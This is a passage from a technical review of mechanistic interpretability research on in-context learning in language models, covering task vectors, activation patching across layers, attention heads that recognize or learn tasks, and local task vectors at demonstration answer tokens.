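In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) provide causal evidence from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged the outputs of selected heads on few-shot prompts and added them to the same heads on prompts without demonstrations, treating each Mamba layer as one head. On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, this improved accuracy in transformers and in Mamba, where the middle layers had a significant effect. It hardly helped Mamba2, a later version of the architecture, although removing the selected heads hurt Mamba2 about as much as it hurt the other models. In two hybrid models, most of the benefit came from the attention layers. The U-shape in Mamba therefore can't be assumed to hold for every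 model without attention.

### Wrong demonstrations

When Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations with incorrect pairs, accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the pairs were wrong, then dropped quickly. The TDNV rose at every layer as the share of wrong pairs grew. When all the outputs were unrelated to their inputs, its U-shaped curve across the layers disappeared, even though the prompts still consisted of input-output pairs. Compression in the middle layers therefore depends on the demonstrations following a common rule.

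Jiang and colleagues explain the 40% limit by noting that the minimum TDNV stays below 1 up to that point, which they take to mean that the spread within tasks is still smaller than the distance between tasks. This interpretation fits an average over pairs of tasks better than the sum in their formula. With five tasks, the sum has 20 terms, so a TDNV of 1 would mean an average term of only 0.05. The value 1 can't be a general threshold if adding tasks raises the sum.

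Wrong labels reduce accuracy more in text classification. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J prompts with 40 demonstrations from 14 classification datasets. Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than with correct labels when half the labels were wrong, and 15 points lower when all the labels were random. Errors may matter less in a letter task because a few correct pairs such as "a → b" almost determine the rule, whereas a few labelled reviews leave many rules possible.

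Accuracy fell most, by 28 points, when they swapped the labels consistently, for example by marking every positive review as negative. The swapped labels are wrong but consistent, so the demonstrations define a new task. Wang, Tse and Zhu found that all their models could learn consistently changed labels from the prompt. Because the TDNV measures agreement rather than correctness, prompts that all use the same swapped labels could form a cluster as tight as the one formed by prompts with the right labels.

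Halawi and colleagues also used early exit to find where the wrong labels take effect. In GPT-J's early layers, predictions were about equally accurate whether the demonstrations had correct or swapped labels, but the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. With swapped labels, GPT-J was right 37% of the time, but stopping after layer 16 raised this to 48%. Disabling only the attention heads above layer 16 had almost the same effect, while disabling only the MLPs made little difference. In these tasks, then, the later layers apply a finished summary, but some of their heads also copy labels from the demonstrations.

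When Jiang and colleagues replaced a single demonstration with a wrong one, accuracy fell more and the TDNV at the last separator was higher if the error came late in the prompt. They also calculated the TDNV at the separator of every demonstration. A wrong pair had its largest effect at the next separator, and each further correct pair reduced the effect.

Averaging would explain why the effect fades, since one wrong pair distorts an average of two pairs more than an average of nine. But a plain average gives all nine pairs the same weight at the last arrow. For late errors to do more harm, the model must therefore give recent demonstrations more weight, perhaps through heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens.

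### The error in a task vector

Adding demonstrations lowered the TDNV at every layer. To check whether longer prompts alone would do this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the same demonstrations instead of adding new ones. Accuracy and TDNV hardly changed, so the improvement comes from new demonstrations.

To describe the improvement, they divide the task vector from prompt $i$, with $K$ demonstrations of task $t$, into three parts:

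$$h_{i,t}(K) = \mu_t(\infty) + b_t(K) + e_{i,t}(K)$$

The first part, $\mu_t(\infty)$, is the ideal vector, the average the model would approach with unlimited demonstrations. The bias, $b_t(K)$, is the average vector from prompts with $K$ demonstrations minus this ideal. The variance part, $e_{i,t}(K)$, is the vector from one particular prompt minus the $K$-demonstration average.

A plot of two tasks with the same query shows both errors. Without demonstrations, the two tasks start at the same point because their prompts are identical. As demonstrations are added, the two tasks' vectors move in different directions, and each task's vectors scatter less around their average.

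Patching provides some evidence that the scatter hurts accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues inserted the average of many task vectors into new prompts, which removes the variance part, accuracy was consistently higher than with individual vectors. This is closer to a causal test than the matching curves are, but it doesn't isolate the scatter between sets of demonstrations, because averaging also removes whatever the individual vectors retained from their dummy queries.

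In the most compressed layer, the bias and the variance both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$. Unlike the bias, the variance is a squared distance, so the typical scatter shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Going from 5 to 20 demonstrations would cut the bias to about a quarter and the scatter to about half. In long prompts, most of the remaining error should therefore come from the particular choice of examples.

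More demonstrations can bring a vector closer to the ideal, but even the ideal vector may not perform the task well. This could explain why extra demonstrations didn't improve task-vector accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' text classification experiments.

Jiang and colleagues derive the two rates for a simplified model with a single layer of linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler formula. Each demonstration is one vector, drawn independently from the same distribution. The output at the query is

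$$h'_q(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i + a_q\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is what demonstration $i$ contributes, scaled by how well it matches the query, and $a_q$ is what the query contributes itself. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h'_q(K)] = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'_q(0)] + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'_q(\infty)]$$

With 4 demonstrations, the average output is still 20% of the way back towards its value without demonstrations, and with 19 it is 5%. The variance also falls as $1/K$, for the same reason that the average of many independent measurements is more reliable than a single one.

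The independence assumption works for a fixed query. If the query varies between prompts, it affects every $a_i$, and adding demonstrations can't average that variation away. In a full transformer, the demonstrations aren't independent even for a fixed query, since the hidden states of each one can contain information from earlier ones. The $1/K$ rate is specific to averaging. The posterior weights that Yan and colleagues found in their small models would normally concentrate on one task much faster.

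The theorem has no sequence of layers, so it can't produce the U-shape, and it doesn't apply to Mamba. It also conflicts with one of the experimental results. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, so a wrong one should do as much harm at the start of the prompt as at the end.

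## Is there a single boundary between recognizing a task and carrying it out?

The peak in the patching curve, the plateau in the masking experiments and the minimum TDNV all lie near the middle of the model. They could all reflect a single boundary, with task recognition below it and task execution above it, but the patching curve could have a peak even if the model had no such boundary. Hendel and colleagues assume the boundary in their method when they treat the layer at the peak as the one where recognition ends and execution begins.

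### Why the patching curve has a peak

A patched vector works if it contains the task and little else that affects the answer. Both conditions can change gradually across layers. Suppose the last arrow picks up information about the task over many layers, and the answer to the dummy query over a partly overlapping range of layers. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

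| Layer | Share of task information present | Share of the state free of the dummy answer | Patched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 16, but the model doesn't switch from recognizing the task to carrying it out there. At layer 24, the vector still contains everything about the task, but patching it in fails because the model mostly outputs "Purple", the answer for the dummy query "Plum". So a failed patch at a late layer doesn't show that the task has disappeared from the hidden state.

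Variengien and Winsor (2023) observed this kind of failure directly in *Look Before You Leap*. Their prompts contain a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as "What is the city of the story?". They took the last token's hidden state from one prompt and patched it into another with a different story and question.

In Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 13 changed nothing. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Patches after layer 27 made it give the first prompt's answer. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, patching in the middle layers led the model to assign the correct mixed answer at least 70% of its usual probability.

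The rising side of the curve can also be misleading. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on the transferred question jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model processes the question over several layers at the question's own tokens. They think the jump only marks the point where attention copies the result to the last token.

The curve can even move while the best layer for steering stays the same. Nadaf patched hidden states between differently worded prompts for the same task and recorded the layer where recovery first reached 50%. On tasks with high recovery, that layer was 12–18 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 24–32 in the instruction-tuned version. The best layer for steering with an added task vector averaged about 11 in both.

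### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

"Recognition" also covers more than one ability. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses "task recognition" in a narrower sense than the one used so far, to mean identifying a task from the inputs and labels alone, without using how they are paired. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, and the model can then rely on what it learned in training. The paper contrasts this with task learning, or picking up a new mapping from the pairs. Task learning is different from task execution, because the model still has to apply the new mapping to the query.

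One study separated recognizing a task from learning it by giving GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models three kinds of prompts from 16 classification datasets. The first kind had correct labels, and the second had random labels, so the model could rely only on recognition. The third replaced the labels with symbols such as numbers, so the model had to learn the mapping. The numbers were reassigned for every prompt because even "0" has a slight association with "negative".

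With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With symbols as labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct labels.

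Pan and colleagues caution that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the new mapping to a pattern from its training. If the two abilities are separate, they may finish at different depths. Gao and Gao found that Qwen 3 4B read invented labels from the prompt well past its middle layers, which suggests that they do.

### Heads that promote the labels and heads that choose between them

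*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for attention heads responsible for each ability. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt.

Their scores compare a head's output $a$ at the last token with the output vectors of the labels, which the output layer uses to score words such as "positive" and "negative". These vectors span a small region of the model's space, the task subspace. With $P$ for the projection onto this subspace, $w_y$ for the output vector of label $y$, and $y^*$ for the correct label, the scores are

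$$\text{TR} = \|Pa\|, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}$$

A head has a high recognition score (TR) if it writes strongly into the task subspace, whichever label it favours. It has a high learning score (TL) if its output there favours the correct label over the others.

A small example shows what the two kinds of heads do. The output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1, 0) for "negative", and the query is a positive review with the hidden state (1, 1, 4). Most of this state lies outside the plane spanned by the two output vectors.

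| Step | Hidden state | Cosine with the label plane | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 4) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the recognition head's output, (3, 3, 0) | (4, 4, 4) | 0.82 | 4 | 4 |
| Add the learning head's output, (1, −1, 0) | (5, 3, 4) | 0.82 | 5 | 3 |

The recognition head moves the state towards the plane, but not towards either label in particular. The learning head then turns the state towards "positive" within the plane. Yang and colleagues measured both effects in Llama 3 8B by adding the outputs of the top 3% of each kind of head to hidden states from earlier layers. The recognition heads increased alignment with the task subspace, while the learning heads increased the gap between the correct label and the others.

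Removing the two kinds of heads also had different effects. Normally, almost all of the model's predictions were labels from the prompt. Without the top recognition heads, only about 20% were. Without the top learning heads, that share dropped by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%, so the model still usually picked a label from the prompt, but often the wrong one.

Changing the prompts gave similar results. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving no usable mapping, removing the learning heads barely mattered. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. This second result is harder to interpret because the model still has to limit its answers to "0" and "1", and the test doesn't show which heads do that.

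In prompts without demonstrations, adding the recognition heads' outputs restored accuracy to roughly few-shot levels, while adding the learning heads' outputs helped less. Yang and colleagues conclude that poor zero-shot performance comes mainly from a lack of task recognition. However, the method puts learning heads at a disadvantage because it sums each head's outputs over many prompts. If a head favours "positive" for one review and "negative" for the next, its outputs largely cancel out. When the task was to write a review with a given sentiment, the learning heads' outputs worked better.

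The name "learning head" may also overstate what these heads do. A head that favours "positive" for a positive review could be carrying out a task the model already learned in training. But these heads remained important when the labels were arbitrary and the model could get the mapping only from the demonstrations. They may therefore contribute to both learning and execution.

Yang and colleagues found the recognition heads in significantly deeper layers than the learning heads, the opposite of what we would expect if recognition came first. This doesn't prove that the order is reversed, because the recognition score counts only what a head writes in the format of the output layer. A head in layer 5 that passes on the task in another format would score low. But the finding does rule out the idea that a model always identifies the possible labels before any head starts to favour the right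 one.

### Reviews separate before the label words appear

The same three researchers, with Yiqiao Zhong, found a related order in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, published at NeurIPS 2025. They measured two properties of the queries' hidden states at each layer. Separability is how accurately a simple classifier can predict each query's correct label from its hidden state. Alignment is how closely the direction that separates the classes matches the difference between the labels' output vectors.

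They prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed the best possible separability. The model reaches that limit only if the two directions match and no unrelated word scores higher than the labels. So a model can distinguish positive from negative reviews internally and still answer with a word other than "positive" or "negative".

This is roughly what happened in Llama 2 70B without demonstrations. Its separability was almost as high as with eight demonstrations, but its accuracy was about 80 points lower. With demonstrations, separability levelled off after the early layers, and alignment rose only after that. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment.

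For these datasets, then, the model does much of the processing needed for classification whether or not it has recognized the task. Demonstrations mainly affect whether it expresses the result in the requested words. This may not be true of other tasks, because predicting ordinary text often requires judging whether a review is favourable but rarely requires finding the next letter of the alphabet.

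Disabling attention heads supported the distinction. When the researchers disabled the top 10% of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, separability fell substantially. Disabling the top induction heads left separability largely intact but disrupted alignment.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| Random heads | 79.1% |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% |
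| Induction heads | 2.5% |

Alignment began to rise quite suddenly. For film reviews, the researchers took the main directions in which the hidden states varied and projected them onto the vocabulary. They got irrelevant words at layer 20 of 80, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable token.

Over the layers after the change, the model gradually removed information unrelated to the labels. The researchers could speed this up by keeping only the ten main directions of variation, which raised early-exit accuracy by more than 10%, especially soon after the change. In the last few layers, unrelated information returned. The study covers only classification, and tasks with open-ended answers have no small set of label words to align with.

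### Training a vector for each layer

An extracted vector can fail at a late layer because of what it contains or because too few layers remain to use it. Yang, Cho, Inoue and Kaize Ding help separate these causes in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (ICLR 2026). They add a vector to the model and adjust its numbers by gradient descent until the model gives the correct answers. Because this vector isn't copied from a hidden state, no dummy query interferes with it.

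The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three word tasks and four classification datasets. Few-shot accuracy was slightly below 80%.

| Where the vector goes | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
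| Last token, every fourth layer | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The extracted vectors did much worse here than in Kwon and colleagues' classification experiments on the same model. One likely reason is that Kwon and colleagues chose a layer for each task, while this comparison used layer 16 for all of them.

Trained vectors beat extracted ones at every layer. They worked best in the early layers, where an extracted vector doesn't yet contain enough about the task. Their accuracy declined with depth, but they still had a clear effect at late layers, where extracted vectors had stopped working. Late layers can therefore still use a suitable vector, so extracted vectors must fail there partly because of what they contain. Because the trained vectors also became less accurate with depth, the number of remaining layers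 probably matters too.

In classification, if the hidden states already separate positive from negative reviews, a late vector may only have to raise the scores of both label words. A fixed vector can't name the right capital this way, because each country needs a different answer. Averaging results over both kinds of task could therefore make late vectors look more capable on the word tasks than they are. Training a vector also shows only what the layers can use, not what the model normally produces.

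The researchers then traced the vectors' effect through the model on film reviews. A vector trained for layer 8 gave random tokens when they projected it onto the vocabulary, and its effect on the label scores built up over several layers. A vector trained for layer 24 gave task-related tokens and affected the scores immediately.

To compare the layers, they fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how a vector $\theta$ added at one layer changes the final hidden state. They split this matrix into two parts:

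$$W = Q\,\Sigma$$

$Q$ rotates a vector without changing its length, and $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks it along certain directions. For instance, if the label direction is (1, 0), an early vector (0, 2) contributes nothing to the label until $Q$ rotates it a quarter turn to (2, 0). A late vector that is already (2, 0) needs only scaling by $\Sigma$, perhaps to (4, 0).

In Llama 3.1 8B, applying only the rotation brought the early vectors much closer to the output vectors of the labels. The later the layer, the less the vectors rotated, and over many layers scaling became the main effect. The researchers take the success of late vectors as evidence against a critical depth beyond which a model can't use a task vector.

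If a vector can carry the task at layer 8 without resembling any label word, searching for recognition heads with a score based on label words will miss recognition at that depth.

### A shared subspace from the middle layers on

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest recent case for two stages. Its main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must answer "moon". Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right after one demonstration and 88% after 24.

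At each of the model's 80 layers, Xu and colleagues found the directions in which hidden states varied most across queries. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer up to about layers 36–40, then stayed similar almost to the end. The researchers call the space that these stable directions span a conceptual subspace. They then corrupted part of the prompt and patched in only the part of the original prompt's hidden state that lay in this subspace.

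| Corrupted part of the prompt | Best layer for the patch | Share of the lost log-probability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | About 40 | 91% |
| Answers in the demonstrations | About 40 | 88% |
| The query | About 42 | 98% |

When the demonstrations were corrupted, recovery declined gradually from layer 40 and dropped sharply only at layer 79. A dummy answer can't explain this decline, because the clean and corrupted prompts had the same query. Xu and colleagues suggest that later patches compete with computations the corrupted demonstrations have already influenced. When the query was corrupted, patching still recovered 82% at layer 78, since at that depth the patched state mostly needs to supply the right answer.

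One account describes the process as construction followed by use. The heads that mattered for the demonstrations were in layers 17–40, and beyond about layer 40 such heads attended more to the query. But heads that process the query within the subspace were already active from about layer 33, so the model began using the subspace several layers before it finished building it.

Xu and colleagues also removed the subspace from the hidden state. Performance dropped markedly but didn't collapse, which indicates the model has other ways to reach the answer. Because they found the subspace by comparing queries, it probably contains more information about the concepts the model is choosing among than about the instruction to name them. The subspace therefore marks a change in how the model processes the query, but not necessarily the point where it recognizes the task.

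### A switch or a gradual change

Several of these experiments did find a rapid change, but at different depths.

| What changes | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label word appears in the main directions of variation | Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| A patched question determines the answer | Pythia 2.8B | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| The conceptual subspace becomes stable | Llama 3.1 70B | 36–40 of 80 | 45–50% |

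Some of this spread must come from differences between the models and tasks. But the transition also appears to be long within individual models. Nadaf compared the best layer for adding a task vector with the first layer at which vocabulary projection showed the correct answer. The median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26, in models with 32 or 42 layers. The true gap may be shorter, because projection can miss answers.

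*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) provides weaker but more recent evidence from reasoning models. The study measured how well hidden states separated tasks that call for different actions. Separation was 61.6% at layer 0, peaked at 73.4% at layer 39 and was 70.5% at the final layer. Some task information was therefore present before the middle layers, and it remained after the model had used it.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers can develop a distinct two-stage circuit. In large pretrained models, the evidence favours a gradual transition from recognizing the task to carrying it out, with some abrupt steps. Middle layers are often the best place to extract a task vector, but the two processes overlap, and some processing of the query doesn't depend on recognizing the task.

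The handover also involves more than one token. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma 1 2B with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a large learned set. Some features detect that the text has just completed a task, for instance at the second word of a pair of opposites. Others help execute the task, and about 90% of their activation in few-shot prompts occurred on the arrows. Disabling the detection features suppressed the execution features. Part of recognition in this model therefore takes place at earlier tokens, where a layer sweep at the last arrow can't locate it.

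## Is the task inferred at the query or at each example's answer?

Hendel and colleagues took their vector from the last separator token, but the model could start inferring the task earlier in the prompt. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the hidden state at "Red" can already hold information about the task from the first demonstration, and the state at "Green" can hold what the second one adds. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the inference starts at these answer tokens. They call the hidden state at a demonstration's answer token a local task vector, and the one at the last separator token a global task vector.

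In their account, attention first carries the information in each demonstration to its own answer token. The last separator then collects this information from all the answer tokens. For some tasks, the local vectors become similar and merge into a global vector. For others, they stay different, and the model needs several of them to answer the query.

The idea builds on the blocking test by Wang and colleagues, in which label words gathered information in the early layers. They also replaced whole demonstrations with the precomputed hidden states of the label words, which made predictions 1.8 times as fast with little loss of performance. So in text classification, the label words hold most of what the model needs from the demonstrations.

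### Tasks that need several examples

Zheng and colleagues compare two tasks in detail. In the first, which they call a knowledge task, the model names capitals, given prompts such as "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is". In the second, which they call a categorization task, the model sees labelled strings, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", and must label the last string 0 if it has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise.

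A single demonstration such as "Japan is Tokyo" is almost enough to identify the task as naming a country's capital. "Cat is 0" is more ambiguous because the label could depend on the word's meaning, first letter or length. Even after inferring that length matters, a model needs examples on both sides of the boundary to find it. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in LLaMA 7B in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. One demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, but the model needed more than seven to exceed 80% on string length.

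Zheng and colleagues also found a difference between the two tasks when they overwrote the hidden states at some of the answer tokens with zeros or random values. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had overwritten the states at every answer token, while accuracy on string length fell gradually as they overwrote more.

They think this difference may reflect two mechanisms, but the tasks could also produce it. One intact capital demonstration still describes the task almost completely, while in the other task each lost string makes the boundary less certain. Removing whole demonstrations from the prompt would probably give similar curves. The test does show that the model needs the answer tokens in both tasks, and that no single one is essential for capitals.

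### Patching answers into a prompt with random labels

To test whether the local vectors are enough, Zheng and colleagues use two prompts with the same number of demonstrations. The original prompt has correct labels. The dummy prompt has different strings with random labels, such as "ox is 1. giraffe is 0. bee is 1", followed by the query. At one layer, they copy the hidden state of each answer token in the original prompt to the corresponding answer token in the dummy prompt. The later layers run as usual.

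They do not change the last "is", so information about the rule can reach it only through attention to the copied states. Random labels contain no rule, so accuracy above chance must come from the local vectors. For comparison, they insert a global vector into a prompt with the query but no demonstrations, much as Hendel and colleagues did.

The table shows the results for LLaMA 7B at the best layer. Prompts for knowledge tasks had four demonstrations, and those for categorization had eight unless the table gives another number. "Averaged" means the vector is an average over many prompts for the task. Averaged local vectors have a separate average for each position in the prompt.

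| Task | Few-shot | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged | Local, one prompt | Local, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of simple strings | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Length of complex strings | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Second number at least as large as first | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Same, 16 demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
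| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Country to capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Person to religion | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

For capitals, both kinds of vector worked, but local vectors did best in layers 6–10 of 32 and the global vector in layers 12–15. This order fits the idea that information gathers at the answer tokens before it reaches the last separator. For string length, the global vector left the model near chance, while local vectors from the middle layers restored part of its accuracy. Patching more of the answer tokens improved accuracy further.

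The gains on categorization are modest. On simple strings, demonstrations raise accuracy 29 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The local vectors recover 16 of those points and the averaged global vector recovers 13. The gap is larger on complex strings, which mix upper- and lower-case letters. There, the local vectors recover 15 of 30 points and the global vector recovers only 6.

The comparison also favours local vectors because their dummy prompt contains labels, which indicate that the answer should be 0 or 1. The global vector has to supply this format as well as the rule. Zheng and colleagues count any output other than 0 or 1 as wrong, and report that after failed global patches the model often ranked such a token first. Inserting the global vector into the same prompt with random labels would show how much of its failure comes from the missing format.

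### Models in which the global vector wins

Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on other models, with less consistent results. Across nine models and the five categorization rows in the table, local vectors from one prompt beat a global vector from one prompt in 34 of 45 cases. In 28 of those, they also beat the averaged global vector. On string length, local vectors beat the averaged global vector by 7–9 points in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

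Vicuna 7B is the clearest exception. When it compared two numbers, the averaged global vector gave 80% accuracy, against 57% for both the local vectors and the ordinary eight-demonstration prompt. In Pythia 12B, the averaged global vector also scored higher on simple strings, with 72% against 59%. Averaging over many prompts uses far more demonstrations than any single prompt contains, which may be why the averaged vector can outperform the few-shot model. These results show that the last separator can hold a usable rule for these tasks, but not that the model forms an equally good one from eight examples.

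The global vector also fails on some knowledge tasks, so its failures aren't confined to categorization. On antonyms, it gave Pythia 2.8B at most 13% accuracy, while local vectors from one prompt gave 63% and the few-shot prompt gave 70%. Here, patching several tokens recovered a task that patching one had missed. Patching only one token might also explain some of the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found across models.

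One control fits the account poorly. Zheng and colleagues averaged the local vectors within a prompt and put that average at every answer token. If the vectors converge in knowledge tasks and complement each other in categorization, the average should work better in knowledge tasks. In LLaMA 7B, it reduced accuracy to zero on all five knowledge tasks but gave 66% on simple strings, the same as the separate vectors. An average of "Beijing" and "Tokyo" may be too unlike any real answer for the later layers to use, while the labels 0 and 1 are easier to average. If so, the control is weak evidence about whether the task information itself converges.

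Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works for every task and model, and they now describe the split between knowledge and categorization as a practical contrast rather than a classification of all tasks. In the 2024 version, they made the stronger claim that task vectors don't exist for rules that need several demonstrations. They also wrote that local vectors did better on every categorization task, although their results for digits were 60% with local vectors and 62% with the averaged global vector.

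They also tried two tasks with longer answers on Llama 3 8B. Local vectors scored 81% on translation and 61% on addition, compared with 79% and 50% for the global vector. With only 100 test items per task, even the larger difference could be partly chance.

### Does the answer token store the example itself?

A local vector could contain a record of the demonstration, such as "a three-character string with label 0", or something more general. In the string task, Zheng and colleagues grouped the hidden states of the answer tokens by string length and by label. The length groups were most distinct at layer 2 and became less so in later layers, while the label groups stayed distinct throughout.

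They then removed the length information. They used a linear method to find the ten directions in the hidden state that best predicted string length, and set every answer token's coordinates along these directions to their averages, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if one of the directions were the first coordinate, with an average of 4, the states (2, 5) and (6, 1) would become (4, 5) and (4, 1).

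Removal in early layers hurt accuracy badly, but from about layer 13 on it made little difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that by then the answer tokens hold a more abstract version of what the demonstration shows about the rule.

It is also possible that the last separator has finished reading the answer tokens by layer 13. But Zheng and colleagues reported in the 2024 version that patching local vectors still helped at around this depth, so at least some of the reading must come later. The length could also survive in a form that a linear method misses. The experiment is good evidence that the later layers don't depend on the original, easily readable code for length, but weaker evidence about what replaces it.

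### Examples that influence each other

"Local" suggests that each demonstration produces its vector independently. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B by cutting connections between tokens. To cut the connection from one token to another, they replaced what the second token receives from the first, in all layers and heads, with what it would receive in a prompt of random words. The separators stayed the same, so the model could still recognize the prompt's format.

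They first kept only the connections that a simple version of the local account needs. Each input could pass information to its own answer, the answers could pass it to the last separator, and so could the query. They then added connections from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Separate examples | Neighbouring examples connected |
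|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Capitalization | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Separate examples are almost enough for past tenses and copying, but not for capitals or capitalization. With 100 test prompts per task, the small differences in the table may be chance, but the drop from 0.88 to 0.41 is far too large for that. In Gemma 2 27B, separate examples worked much better for capitals (0.80, against 0.89 for the full model) but still failed for capitalization (0.34, against 1.00).

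Bakalova and colleagues also found that, in the country-to-capital task, the connections between answers mainly pass on that the outputs are cities, and those between inputs that the inputs are countries. The specific city or country made no difference. An answer token can therefore already reflect what kind of inputs and outputs the earlier examples had when the last separator attends to it.

The connections from the answers to the last separator carry the relation between inputs and answers. When the researchers replaced the contents of these connections with those from mismatched pairs, such as "France, London" and "Canada, Beijing", the model failed on four of the five tasks. It kept over 90% of its accuracy on the fifth, naming a person's sport. A person's name and any sport seem to be enough to identify that task, which may help explain why wrong labels sometimes do little harm.

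This refines the local account without contradicting it. Zheng and colleagues copy their local vectors from a complete prompt, so the vectors already include anything that later examples picked up from earlier ones. In their capital task, saliency scores were higher for later examples, which they take as a sign that information accumulates along the prompt. They didn't find this trend in the string-length task.

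### A test with ambiguous verbs

The influence of examples on each other matters most when some of them are misleading. Verbs such as "put" and "spread" have the same form in the present and past tense, so the example "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues wrote prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way.

The full model still answered 95% of them correctly. With separate examples, accuracy dropped to 56%, mostly because the model copied the query. Connecting only neighbouring examples raised it to 68%, and adding more connections raised it to about 90%.

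The clear examples might correct the ambiguous ones, so that "put, put" comes to represent the past tense. Or the ambiguous examples might change the representation of clear ones such as "go, went", so that these have more influence. To find out which, the researchers replaced the information the last separator received from one group of answers at a time, using replacements from prompts whose demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear.

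| Answers replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous | All-ambiguous prompt | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous | All-clear prompt | 0.94 |
| Clear | All-ambiguous prompt | 0.02 |
| Clear | All-clear prompt | 0.46 |

The replacements in the last row are good past-tense examples from an unambiguous prompt, but accuracy still falls by almost half. The clear examples in the mixed prompt must therefore contain something they gained from being next to ambiguous ones. Replacing the ambiguous answers had no such effect, which rules out the first explanation. The model resolves part of the conflict between examples before the last separator collects them.

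### Looking up the right label

Once the answer tokens hold this information, the model could combine all of it into a task at the last separator, or it could search there for the demonstrations that resemble the query. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, argue that it searches. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models on six sentence-classification datasets, mostly with four demonstrations.

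They describe three steps. The model first encodes each text at the separator before its label. It then copies this encoding into the label token, which represents both the text and the label. Finally, the query's separator attends to label tokens whose texts resemble the query and copies their labels. This last step works like an induction head, except that it matches whole texts by meaning instead of matching repeated words.

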